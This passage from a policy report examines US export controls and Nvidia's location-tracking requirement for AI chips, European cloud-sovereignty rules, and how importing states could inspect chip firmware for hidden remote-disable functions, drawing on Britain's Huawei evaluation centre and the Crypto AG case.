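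Investors had some warning. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. That May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but it had not decided what the replacement would contain. Anyone who built a data centre mainly for Chinese customers was betting that the US government would keep tolerating a way around its own controls. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers now needs a licence too, and has a much stronger complaint about the rules changing.

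Large investments depend on the outcome. In the first nine months of 2026 Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing, 35 per cent of all the investment it approved. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had not pulled out but had become "more selective", and that projects relying on Chinese customers might struggle to find funding. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project thought that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. He said operators may have signed deals for large amounts of electricity in anticipation of AI demand, with half of that capacity reserved for Chinese clients. This is one person's estimate, and data centres with other customers should fare better.

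Economists call this a hold-up problem. Before an investment, both sides can walk away, so each has to offer acceptable terms. Once one side has spent the money, the other can demand more, because the first now stands to lose its investment. The UAE negotiated while it still had investment to offer and could make some of it conditional on chip supply. An operator in Johor with a finished building and a long electricity contract has much less to bargain with, because a hall designed for AI servers earns little without them.

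The burden also falls unevenly. Garekar describes a two-tier system in Singapore, with strict licensing for local and other non-American operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. This gives customers in Singapore who need computing power quickly a new reason to choose an American cloud. Their doing so makes smuggling easier to police, but it weakens digital sovereignty by moving more of the region's computing under American control, even if the chips never leave Singapore.

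Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement added another condition on 30 November. Earlier that month, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, in Tom's Hardware, covered a report that cloud providers in the region would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Governments there do not seem to have taken a public position on the requirement. The clearest reaction from the trade is still Richard Rudometkin's conditional acceptance, which he gave to Martin. Neither BIS nor Nvidia has promised that the tool will help anyone get chips approved.

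A Malaysian neocloud therefore needs a US licence for new chips, Nvidia's software to show where they are, and a Malaysian permit if it wants to move them abroad. It can still object to the licensing rule. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, pointed out the day after the announcement that it was "still an interim rule". BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, but existing data centres with large Chinese customers must have their licences four weeks later, so they will probably have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the rule.

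## Europe: buying American chips while trying to depend on them less

None of the five countries that Washington singled out in November 2026 is in Europe, but the worldwide part of the rule covers European data centres with large Chinese customers. Most EU members are military allies of the United States, and the EU has accepted the aim of the American controls. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with the American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern".

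European governments object that an order from Washington could stop a hospital, ministry or court from working. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) cites the risk that foreign decisions could disrupt services. Three non-EU companies control over 70 per cent of the European cloud market. EU providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered.

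This worry is mostly about cloud services, which were involved in the incidents that alarmed Europeans most. A cloud provider runs the customer's software on its own machines, so it can close an account within minutes and copy the data in it. Once a chip vendor has delivered its chips, it can only withhold updates, spare parts and future deliveries, unless the chips can be disabled remotely or need a renewable licence.

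### The prosecutor's email and the French Senate

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. American companies generally may not provide services to a person under such sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

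Microsoft gave a different account. Its president, Brad Smith, said that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. A spokesperson said Microsoft had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The two accounts are compatible, because the court could have kept its service while Khan lost his, but neither establishes who disconnected him. If the court did it to protect everyone else's email, the sanctions worked without Microsoft cutting anyone off. In either case, an official in the Netherlands lost his email because of a decision in Washington. Later in 2025, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government.

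In April 2025, shortly before the story broke, Smith had tried to reassure Europeans. He promised that Microsoft would challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and would keep back-up copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use. A similar promise would protect buyers of AI chips less. A European company with a copy of Nvidia's firmware could keep installing the existing version, but it could not make a chip accept a corrected version without the firmware signing key.

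The other incident concerned access to data under the CLOUD Act of 2018, which The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns as Rubio directs diplomats to defend* (2026) describes. The Act lets US authorities with a warrant or similar legal order demand data from American technology companies, wherever the companies store it. It does not empower the authorities to shut a service down.

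On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. He said he could not, but that it had never happened and that Microsoft challenges requests it considers unfounded. He described the law accurately, and any American cloud company would have had to give the same answer.

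Neither incident is good evidence about chips. Running Nvidia chips in its own building does not expose a French company's customer files to the CLOUD Act, because Nvidia does not hold the files. Khan's case is more relevant, since it shows that American law can make a supplier drop a particular customer. But Khan lost a service that stops when the supplier withdraws it, whereas a chip on the court's premises would have kept working.

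### Washington defends the CLOUD Act

On 23 November 2026 Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, sent a cable telling American diplomats to challenge foreign objections to the CLOUD Act. They were to raise the matter with their counterparts by 19 December, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters: Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026). The State Department has not published the cable, which is known from a Reuters report.

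Rubio was also defending American sales. *Marco Rubio Tells Diplomats to Push for US Cloud Firms' Access* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the cable warned that a French certification, SecNumCloud, and a draft EU law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, could shut American companies out of some government cloud contracts. SecNumCloud limits how much of a provider non-European shareholders may own and requires protection against foreign legal demands. American business had made the same complaint in July, when *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion* (Heiber, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that Europe was excluding American firms and undermining the partnership that transatlantic security depends on.

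Washington has a fair point about the Act itself, because the EU now has a similar power. Under the e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, a judge in one member state can order a company that offers services in the EU to produce data for a criminal case, wherever the data is stored. But such powers expose Europe much more than the US, because American companies hold a great deal of European governments' data, while European companies hold very little of the US government's.

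### The 2025 rule that would have divided the single market

Europe's clearest dispute with the United States over the chips themselves came from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers. Ten EU members, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, were among the 18 close partners with almost unrestricted access to chips. The other 17 EU members, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, were in the middle tier with most of the world.

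A middle-tier country could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips in total by the end of 2027. Small orders did not count towards this limit, a government that signed an agreement with Washington could double it, and companies that met American security standards could apply for separate, larger allowances. But the Commission was about to propose "gigafactories", very large AI data centres with around 100,000 chips each, so a single one in Warsaw would have required twice Poland's basic allowance.

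The tiers also conflicted with the EU's single market, in which goods are supposed to move freely. Under the rule, a company moving chips from Berlin to Warsaw would have needed American permission to re-export them to a country with a quota, even though EU law treats that shipment like one from Berlin to Munich.

On the day of the announcement, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said in a joint statement that the EU should be able to buy American chips "without limitations", and that the bloc was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". They objected to the restrictions on an ally but did not dispute that the United States may control its exports. Singapore makes a similar argument when it asks for trusted access.

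The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply. It cited, among other reasons, the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had downgraded. No European buyer hit a quota, but the episode showed that Washington could ration chips to half of the EU by publishing a regulation, without any control built into the chip. Washington could still do this, because the November 2026 rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to its list.

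### What the cloud sovereignty criteria measure

In October 2025 the European Commission published criteria for judging the independence of companies bidding to provide cloud services to EU institutions. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) divides sovereignty into eight objectives: strategic, legal, data and AI, operational, supply chain, technology, security, and environmental. Evaluators give each service a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) from 0 to 4 on each objective. The lowest becomes the service's overall level, so a strong legal structure cannot make up for a weak supply chain.

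The table combines the definitions of the levels with the requirements in the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*.

| Level | Who controls the service | If a foreign supplier cuts off its technology |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | Non-EU parties only, under non-EU law | No requirement |
| SEAL-1 | Non-EU parties only; EU law applies on paper but is hard to enforce | No requirement |
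| SEAL-2 | Non-EU parties indirectly; EU law applies | The service continues without updates or security patches |
| SEAL-3 | Non-EU parties only marginally | Guaranteed continuity of operations |
| SEAL-4 | The EU completely | No critical non-EU supplier to lose |

Bidders that reach the required level then compete on a separate score:

sovereignty score = sum over the eight objectives of (points earned ÷ maximum points) × weight

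Supply chain has the largest weight, at 20 per cent. Strategic, operational and technology sovereignty count for 15 per cent each, the legal, data and security objectives for 10 per cent each, and the environment for 5 per cent. If a provider earned only half the points for supply chain and technology because it relied on American hardware, but full points for everything else, it would score 82.5 per cent.

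The criteria do cover chips. Under supply chain, evaluators consider where the hardware comes from, which jurisdiction governs the firmware that controls it, and who governs the distribution of software updates. The last of these is close to the question of who holds the firmware signing key. Under technology, evaluators assess how independent Europe is in processors and accelerators, which include AI chips.

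The criteria take account of this dependence but do not disqualify bidders for it. The Commission set SEAL-2 as the minimum for its contract. In later guidance, it conceded that SEAL-4, the top level, is "not today relevant" because Europe depends on foreign supply chains for chips and other hardware, and it suggested relaxing that level for the time being. If no bidder can reach the top level, it does not help a buyer choose between them.

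The Commission awarded the contract, worth €180 million over six years, to four groups of European providers on 17 April 2026. Most reached SEAL-3, according to webhosting.today's *The EU just defined what sovereign cloud means* (2026), and one of the winners involves a joint venture with Google. The guidance associates SEAL-3 with "no exposure of Member States to export control measures". A cloud built on American processors seems unlikely to meet that description literally, since US export controls apply to the processors no matter who owns the cloud. SEAL-3 seems to describe the provider's legal and operational independence much better than its hardware.

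Evaluators also rely heavily on what bidders declare about themselves. The Commission lists this as a lesson learned, because checking the declarations took a lot of work. A bidder can describe its own staff and contracts accurately, but it would have to rely on Nvidia's account of what the firmware in Nvidia's chips can do.

### What the Cloud and AI Development Act would change

On 3 June 2026, the Commission proposed making such criteria law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both approve the proposal. It was still going through the legislature on 18 November, when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) was last updated.

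The Act would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy:

1. The provider is established in the EU and keeps its infrastructure and its customers' data there.
2. An independent auditor checks the service. A foreign-owned provider can qualify if it can prevent foreign access and disruption, and if its owner cannot make it apply foreign sanctions or embargoes.
3. Neither the provider nor its subcontractors are under foreign control, unless the Commission has made an exception, and their staff are EU citizens.
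4. The provider has full transparency and control over its supply chain, with no foreign interference, in the summary given by Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*.

Member states would have a year after the Act takes effect to assess which public services need levels 2 to 4. Everything else in the public sector would need level 1. A body that had to change provider would get at most another 12 months, so even if the Act became law in 2027, some moves could last into 2029. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Commission could later extend the system to private companies in critical sectors.

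The levels treat processors differently from the 2025 criteria. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) place hardware "outside of the scope" of all four levels but cover software. As drafted, a cloud running entirely on Nvidia chips could reach level 4, the top tier. Großwald writes that this tier, which includes defence, would effectively require hardware made in the EU, but the annex does not support that reading.

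The exclusion may not extend to firmware. The annex takes its definitions from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which defines software as the part of a system that consists of computer code and hardware as the physical part. The annex does not mention firmware by name, but firmware is computer code, so it should count as software.

If so, the Act would affect foreign-held controls on chips. From level 2 upwards, a provider that uses software from a non-EU company would have to block any remote features that could seriously tamper with or disrupt a system, including during updates. Security-relevant components would need source code audits. The provider would also need a plan for switching to an alternative if the vendor failed or a foreign country imposed restrictions.

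A European cloud could meet part of this today by testing each firmware update before installing it and refusing any that restricted the chips. The audits would be harder, because Nvidia does not publish its chips' firmware and would have to let a European auditor read it. A renewable licence could hardly pass, because its purpose is to let someone elsewhere stop the chip. If the United States required such licences, a European cloud might have to choose between new American chips and sensitive public contracts. A location check that only measured delay would not disrupt anything, so it would raise questions about data but not about remote features.

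Under the proposal's exceptions, a public body could buy an unrecognised service if no adequate alternative existed or if compliance would cost too much, and it could plausibly make that case for large-scale AI computing. In tenders for innovative cloud and AI services, buyers would have to give credit for European-made hardware, but that credit must be "ancillary and not decisive".

In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Warso and Irion (2026) think the Act is likely to preserve the status quo. They argue that it presents reliance on foreign providers as a question of sovereignty but handles it as a problem of information security. The hardware exclusion supports their view, since hardware is where Europe has the fewest alternatives. But a strict rule would have been impossible to follow, as the Commission had just discovered with SEAL-4.

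Two other proposals deal with hardware. A revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act addresses supply-chain risks, which may be why the Commission left hardware out of the cloud levels. Commentators have mostly read the revision as aimed at Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Chips Act 2.0, which the Commission proposed together with the cloud law, would promote investment in advanced semiconductors and encourage European buyers to order them, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* summary. It would succeed a 2023 law that set a target of 20 per cent of world chip production by 2030. Neither chips law would give Europe a substitute for Nvidia's chips soon, because designing such a chip and building the software around it takes many years.

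### Gigafactories with American chips

The EU is buying more computing power. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories. It hopes to raise more than €10 billion of public money, including contributions from member states, and perhaps another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion of this had been committed and that "the chips remain American".

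Each project will choose its own suppliers, and Nvidia is the most likely choice. Europe's flagship supercomputer, JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, already uses about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The French company SiPearl has designed a processor for another part of the machine, but it is a general-purpose processor rather than an AI chip, and TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan. A few European start-ups design chips for running trained models, but none yet has a product that could replace Nvidia's for training large ones.

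The gigafactories would still reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies. If a European operator runs the building, no American company can close a customer's account, and data there are much harder to reach under the CLOUD Act. Europe would continue to depend on the vendor for firmware and on Washington to allow deliveries. Tackling the cloud dependence first seems sensible, because it has already caused trouble and is easier to fix. As a result, Europe will own many more American chips in five years than it does now, and will care more about what a foreign party can do through them.

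### Reactions to Nvidia's neocloud requirement

Under Nvidia's announcement of 30 November, a neocloud based in Amsterdam or London would have to run Fleet Intelligence, just as one in Johor would.

The trade press covered the move at once. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) opened by observing that control over Nvidia's chips would no longer stop at the border, and attributed the move to pressure in Washington. In Germany, Seyfferth's *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (2026) explained to customers who rent the chips what data Fleet Intelligence collects and what they should clarify.

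Neither the Commission nor any European government appears to have taken a public position in the first days after the announcement, and no large European operator seems to have objected. The operators' silence is weak evidence of what they think, because Nvidia has invested in two of the largest European neoclouds, Nebius and Nscale, and both need its next generation of chips. Officials may be waiting for details that Nvidia has not yet given.

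Data protection is the most obvious legal question. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, which does not normally include a chip's temperature or serial number. An internet address can sometimes be personal data, but the address of a server in a data centre usually identifies a company. The GDPR is therefore probably a small obstacle, unless an operator assigns machines to individual users and the readings show when each user was working.

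Commercial secrecy is a more serious concern, because the readings could reveal when a European AI company was training a large model, and US authorities could demand them from Nvidia. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to take adequate measures to stop foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with European or national law. A neocloud that sent its readings to Nvidia would need to consider whether a later request from BIS could create such a conflict. That would depend on what the readings reveal and what the neocloud has promised its customers.

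The Cloud and AI Development Act could turn this into a direct conflict. At levels 1 to 3, customer data must stay in the EU unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise, and the annex counts "metadata and telemetry data" as customer data. A neocloud could argue that readings from its own machines are not its customers' data, which is convincing for fan speeds but less so for utilisation figures from a machine that only one ministry uses. Moving Nvidia's portal to a European data centre would keep the readings in the EU. But if the neocloud were foreign-owned, the move would not satisfy level 2, which also requires foreign-controlled providers to prevent foreign companies from gaining access to customer data.

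Nvidia's requirement exempts American neoclouds, so it also works against the EU's attempt to favour European providers. If the Act passes as drafted, a Finnish neocloud might have to ask Nvidia for an exemption before it could bid for its own government's contracts.

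## Whether an importer can check what a foreign-held control does

The European Union's proposed cloud law would probably require auditors to read firmware that Nvidia does not publish. Any importing state told that a chip only reports its location has a similar problem. To believe this, it has to rule out hidden functions in the chips it already has and know that nobody will add them later.

### Five ways to look for hidden functions

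Engineers can read the firmware's source code, rebuild the firmware from that source, watch what the chip sends over a network, test the chip in a laboratory, or take samples apart and compare their circuits with the design. Some of these checks need much more help from the vendor than others.

| Check | What the vendor must hand over | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading source code | The complete code, including parts from other companies | Reviewers recognised no harmful function in the code they read |
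| Rebuilding the firmware | The code, the build tools and their exact settings | The code that reviewers read produces the firmware that the vendor ships |
| Watching network traffic | Nothing, although a list of expected messages helps | The chip contacted no unexpected party during the test |
| Laboratory testing | Ordinary chips, although design documents help | The chip behaved as promised in the conditions that the laboratory tried |
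| Physical inspection | The layout files that the factory used | The circuits in the samples match the design |

Source code is a program as programmers wrote it, so reviewers can see what the firmware would do in situations that have not arisen yet, such as receiving a shutdown command. But a skilled programmer can disguise a backdoor as an ordinary mistake. For example, if the code does not check the length of an incoming message, an outsider may be able to take control of the device by sending one that is too long. A reviewer who notices the missing check cannot tell whether the programmer left it out on purpose. Vendors also treat source code as a trade secret, though Microsoft has let governments read Windows code under controlled conditions since 2003.

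A chip does not run source code. It runs a binary, the machine-readable file that a program called a compiler produces from the source. A vendor could therefore show inspectors harmless code and ship a binary that contains something extra. Comparing the two is harder than it sounds, because the same source can yield different binaries if the compiler version or even the date changes. Developers in Reproducible Builds (2019), a free-software project, try to remove such differences so that independent parties can build the same program and agree on whether someone has compromised it. Reproducible Builds also describes small files that record the build environment, so that others can recreate it later. For an AI chip, the check would work like this:

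1. The vendor gives inspectors the source code, the build tools and the settings.
2. The inspectors build the firmware on their own computers.
3. They compare their binary with the one that the vendor ships. They ignore the vendor's signature, which they cannot produce without the firmware signing key.
4. They ask a chip for an attestation and compare its firmware measurement with their own binary.

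The last step shows that the chip is running the firmware inspectors reviewed, but only if the chip measures its firmware accurately, and the vendor designed the circuit that does the measuring. Inspectors also have to examine the build tools, because a doctored compiler can insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed this in 1984.

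An operator can monitor network traffic without the vendor's permission. This works well for detecting telemetry and location checks, because both have to send data. Encryption hides the contents of a message from the operator, but not its size, timing or destination. But monitoring can't detect a function that sends nothing. A remote disable could stay inactive for years until its command arrived, possibly inside a file the operator expected, such as a driver update.

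A laboratory can test a chip under conditions that a working data centre would avoid. Testers can set its clock forward to look for a hidden expiry date, cut its network connection or send it malformed messages. But they are very unlikely to find a secret trigger by trial and error. If a chip stopped only when it received one particular 128-bit number, a laboratory trying a billion numbers a second would need about 5 × 10²¹ years on average to find it.

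Technicians can physically inspect a chip by removing its layers one at a time, photographing them with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the layout files. In an experiment published in 2023, researchers in Bochum, Germany, used this method to look for 40 small changes in four chips and found 37. The three they missed were all in the most modern chip, which was made with a 28-nanometre process. Nvidia's current AI chips use a much finer process. The method also detects only differences from the layout files, so it would not expose a circuit that the vendor had deliberately included in them.

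Physical inspection destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If someone has altered a share *p* of a large shipment, the chance of missing every altered chip in *n* random samples is:

chance of missing them all = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Inspectors would have to destroy about 300 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of catching an alteration present in 1 per cent of a shipment. If only ten chips in a shipment of 100,000 were altered, inspectors would have to destroy about a quarter of the shipment for the same chance.

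### Britain's centre for inspecting Huawei equipment

The best-documented attempt by a state to inspect foreign equipment is Britain's scrutiny of Huawei's telephone and broadband network equipment. Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network, and later supplied most of the other large operators. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Its staff read Huawei's code, tested individual products and recreated parts of operators' networks to look for weaknesses as an attacker would.

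Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and funded it entirely, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015). But the centre's main obligation was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ sponsored the staff's security clearances, which were at the level intelligence officers need, and the managing director at the time had worked at GCHQ for 40 years.

In 2013 a parliamentary committee questioned whether Huawei employees could be independent enough to evaluate the company's products, and recommended that GCHQ employ the evaluators instead. Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, rejected this in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He argued that Huawei's non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers would make it harder for outsiders to get complete access to its products, and recommended closer supervision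 of the evaluation centre instead. From 2014 a GCHQ executive chaired an oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, and Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence each year.

The equivalent for AI chips might be a laboratory in Kuala Lumpur that Nvidia paid for and Malaysian intelligence vetted. Huawei accepted such an arrangement because it wanted to sell to a country that distrusted it. Nvidia has less reason to accept one while importers compete for its chips.

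### What the inspectors found

The HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied in 2015 that Britain had sufficiently reduced any risks from Huawei's equipment, and its report *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) gives the same conclusion for 2016–17. By then, however, the inspectors had discovered that Huawei's headquarters had sent the centre only part of the source code, and that its engineers could not build a product repeatedly and get the same binary. After more than six years of inspections, nobody could show that the code the inspectors had read was the code running on British networks.

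Huawei sent the code again in new packages, each containing more of it than the last. The company also tried to make four products rebuildable and had succeeded with one by July 2018, when the HCSEC Oversight Board lowered its assurance to "limited" in its *Annual Report 2018* (2018).

No British operator could deploy even that one product, because it depended on other software that did not fit their networks. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) traced the trouble to how Huawei built its software. The build machines contained leftovers from earlier jobs, some compilers gave inconsistent results, and the centre could not easily recreate many of the build environments. The board concluded that matching source code to binaries was impractical on any useful scale until Huawei changed its build process.

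The centre also reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018. In one version of Huawei's 4G base station software, the inspectors counted 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had only six full copies but still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. In places, programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one, which would mislead anyone checking the code.

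The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that directed this work, did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) quotes that judgement. The judgement is evidence against deliberate sabotage, but it does not show that the equipment is safe, because attackers can also use accidental flaws and badly organised code makes deliberate flaws easier to hide.

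By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight product builds to their source code, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). But each match was a special project, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei could continue them. Four British operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, which increased the inspectors' work. When Huawei fixed one set of critical flaws, it introduced another major problem. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records fixes by Huawei for all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported in 2020, but no overall improvement in the company's software quality.

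The NCSC considered these discoveries a sign that the system was working. That is fair, because British operators learned about hundreds of weaknesses and could act on them. But the HCSEC Oversight Board never regained enough confidence to assure ministers that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. Even a perfect match between source code and binary would not have been enough, because, as the board pointed out, a match does not show whether the code is secure.

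Nvidia's data-centre chips might be easier to inspect than Huawei's network products in one respect, because there are far fewer kinds of them. If Nvidia supplied the same firmware everywhere, inspectors in several countries could divide the work and compare results. Britain's inspectors could not benefit from foreign analysis of Huawei's products because they had no evidence that other countries used the same versions.

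### Why Britain removed the equipment anyway

In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei keep a limited role in 5G networks. It reversed that decision six months later because of American sanctions, not because the centre had found a backdoor.

In May 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, so Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, perhaps with new and untested design tools. The NCSC thought gaining confidence in the redesigned equipment would be extremely hard and "may be impossible". The American rule also seemed to prevent Huawei from sending designs and binaries to its own inspection centre. To keep the centre running, Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move it into a separate company, and the move took place in November 2020.

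UK ministers banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and ordered them to remove all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK Government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020). The UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) describes the legal directions it later sent to 35 operators. Civil Service World's *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost* gives the expected cost of the ban and removal. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* says the government stopped publishing the board's reports on the inspections after 2021.

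A third country had disrupted an inspection system that Britain and Huawei both wanted to continue. States that import Nvidia chips would be more exposed, because the country whose controls they wanted to inspect could also block the inspection. US export controls can cover chip designs and source code as well as finished chips, so the US government could forbid Nvidia to give inspectors the designs or code. An agreement to allow inspections would need promises from both Nvidia and the US government.

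### Crypto AG: a manipulated product that buyers trusted

More than 120 governments bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company, during the Cold War and afterwards. In February 2020 the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies had the encryption in many of its machines weakened, which let them read customers' messages. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, but the CIA kept its own until 2018.

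Some customers became suspicious. After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina suspected that its machines were compromised. A Crypto AG expert persuaded Argentine officials that the weakness lay in an older speech scrambler, and they kept buying. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. Bühler did not know about the CIA's role in the company, and Iran soon resumed its purchases, according to a CIA history that the journalists obtained.

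These customers had the machines in their own buildings, and many had intelligence services that could study them. Weakened encryption is unusually hard to notice, because the machine works normally and its messages still look scrambled. A dormant remote disable would also be hard to notice, since the chip would perform well until someone triggered the disable. Inspectors now have better tools than most of Crypto AG's customers had, and security researchers around the world study Nvidia's products. But the case shows that decades of satisfactory use are poor evidence that a device is harmless. The Soviet Union and China had no public proof, but they rightly distrusted the company's links with the West, so they never bought the machines.

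### Why a clean inspection cannot prove that a chip is safe

An inspector who finds a backdoor has proved that it exists. One who finds nothing may have examined a harmless chip or missed a well-hidden function. How reassuring the result should be depends on how likely a backdoor seemed beforehand (*p*) and how likely the inspection was to find one if it existed (*d*):

remaining probability of a backdoor = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

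Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a chip contains a backdoor. If an inspection would catch half of all backdoors, a clean result lowers that chance to about 5 per cent. If it would catch nine in ten, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. Inspection is therefore worthwhile, but the chance never reaches zero, and nobody knows how likely an inspection is to catch a backdoor that a capable intelligence agency has tried to hide.

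A clean result also applies only to the version the inspectors examined, because whoever holds the firmware signing key can authorise different code the next day. The NCSC wanted the centre in Banbury to evaluate every relevant Huawei product at least once every two years, and the centre managed this on average with about 40 staff. Vendors usually release updates much more often. Inspectors cannot safely skip minor updates either. The HCSEC Oversight Board warned in 2016 that a small change in a version number did not always mean a small change in the code.

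### Open designs and approval of updates

Much of this difficulty arises because the products are closed, and engineers know how to build more open ones. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a fully open-source security processor, so an importing state could read its design and firmware without asking the vendor.

Parts of such a processor already exist. OpenTitan is an open design for a small security chip that checks a computer's firmware when the computer starts, and Google announced in February 2025 that production of the first commercial chips had begun. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have backed Caliptra, an open design that other companies can build into their processors to measure firmware and attest to it. An importer could examine how a chip with such a module produces its attestations, instead of relying entirely on the vendor's description.

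A separate security processor would also be easier to inspect physically, because it does not need the newest manufacturing process. The Bochum researchers found every change they were looking for in chips with features of 40 nanometres or more. If a factory made the processor with features that large, inspectors could compare samples with the published design and have good reason to trust the result.

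Reproducible builds would let several states check each firmware release independently, so a vendor would have to conceal any hidden function from all of them. If the chip also loaded only firmware that the importing state had signed, the vendor could not change the inspected code on its own. The importer would rebuild each update, compare it with the previous version and concentrate on the differences. This would take much less work than inspecting all the code again each time, if the vendor kept its updates small. Huawei's updates often changed a significant part of the product.

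While an importer reviews a published security fix, attackers can study it to learn how to exploit chips that do not have it yet. The importer would therefore need a fast procedure for urgent fixes, but a vendor could use it to hurry a harmful change past the reviewers. States with few specialists would find these reviews hardest. Even Britain struggled to recruit enough people who had the technical skills and could pass the security checks.

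Even with an open module, the rest of the chip is still closed. Nvidia has published part of its Linux driver since 2022, but not the firmware that the driver loads onto the chip. An importer could confirm that an open module reports only a location and still not know whether the processor beside it has an undisclosed way to shut down. To rule that out with any confidence, the importer would need access to the firmware and design of the whole chip, which Nvidia has strong commercial reasons to refuse.

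## Whether the holder of the control would use it as leverage

An importing state might refuse to buy Nvidia's chips even if Nvidia gave inspectors its firmware and chip designs and the state was satisfied that it knew everything the chips could do. If an official in Washington could stop the chips, knowing how would not help the importer much in a dispute over trade, sanctions or a war. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) compares 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware and concludes that the main objection to remote disable is "political, not technical". Many states would refuse to give one foreign party so much leverage.

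### What a control in the chip adds

Exporting states already have leverage without a chip-level control. The table compares what they can do now with what such a control would let them do.

| Action against an importer | Needs a control in the chip? | Effect on chips already running |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to license new sales | No | None at first, but capacity shrinks as chips wear out |
| Withholding updates and support | No | They keep running, with flaws that nobody fixes |
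| Ordering an American operator to drop a customer | No | The customer loses access at once |
| Letting a renewable licence lapse | Yes | They stop or slow down when the licence expires |
| Sending a remote-disable command | Yes | They stop or slow down at once |

Refusing sales affects future supply, but a licence or a remote disable also puts at risk the chips an importer has already bought and is running.

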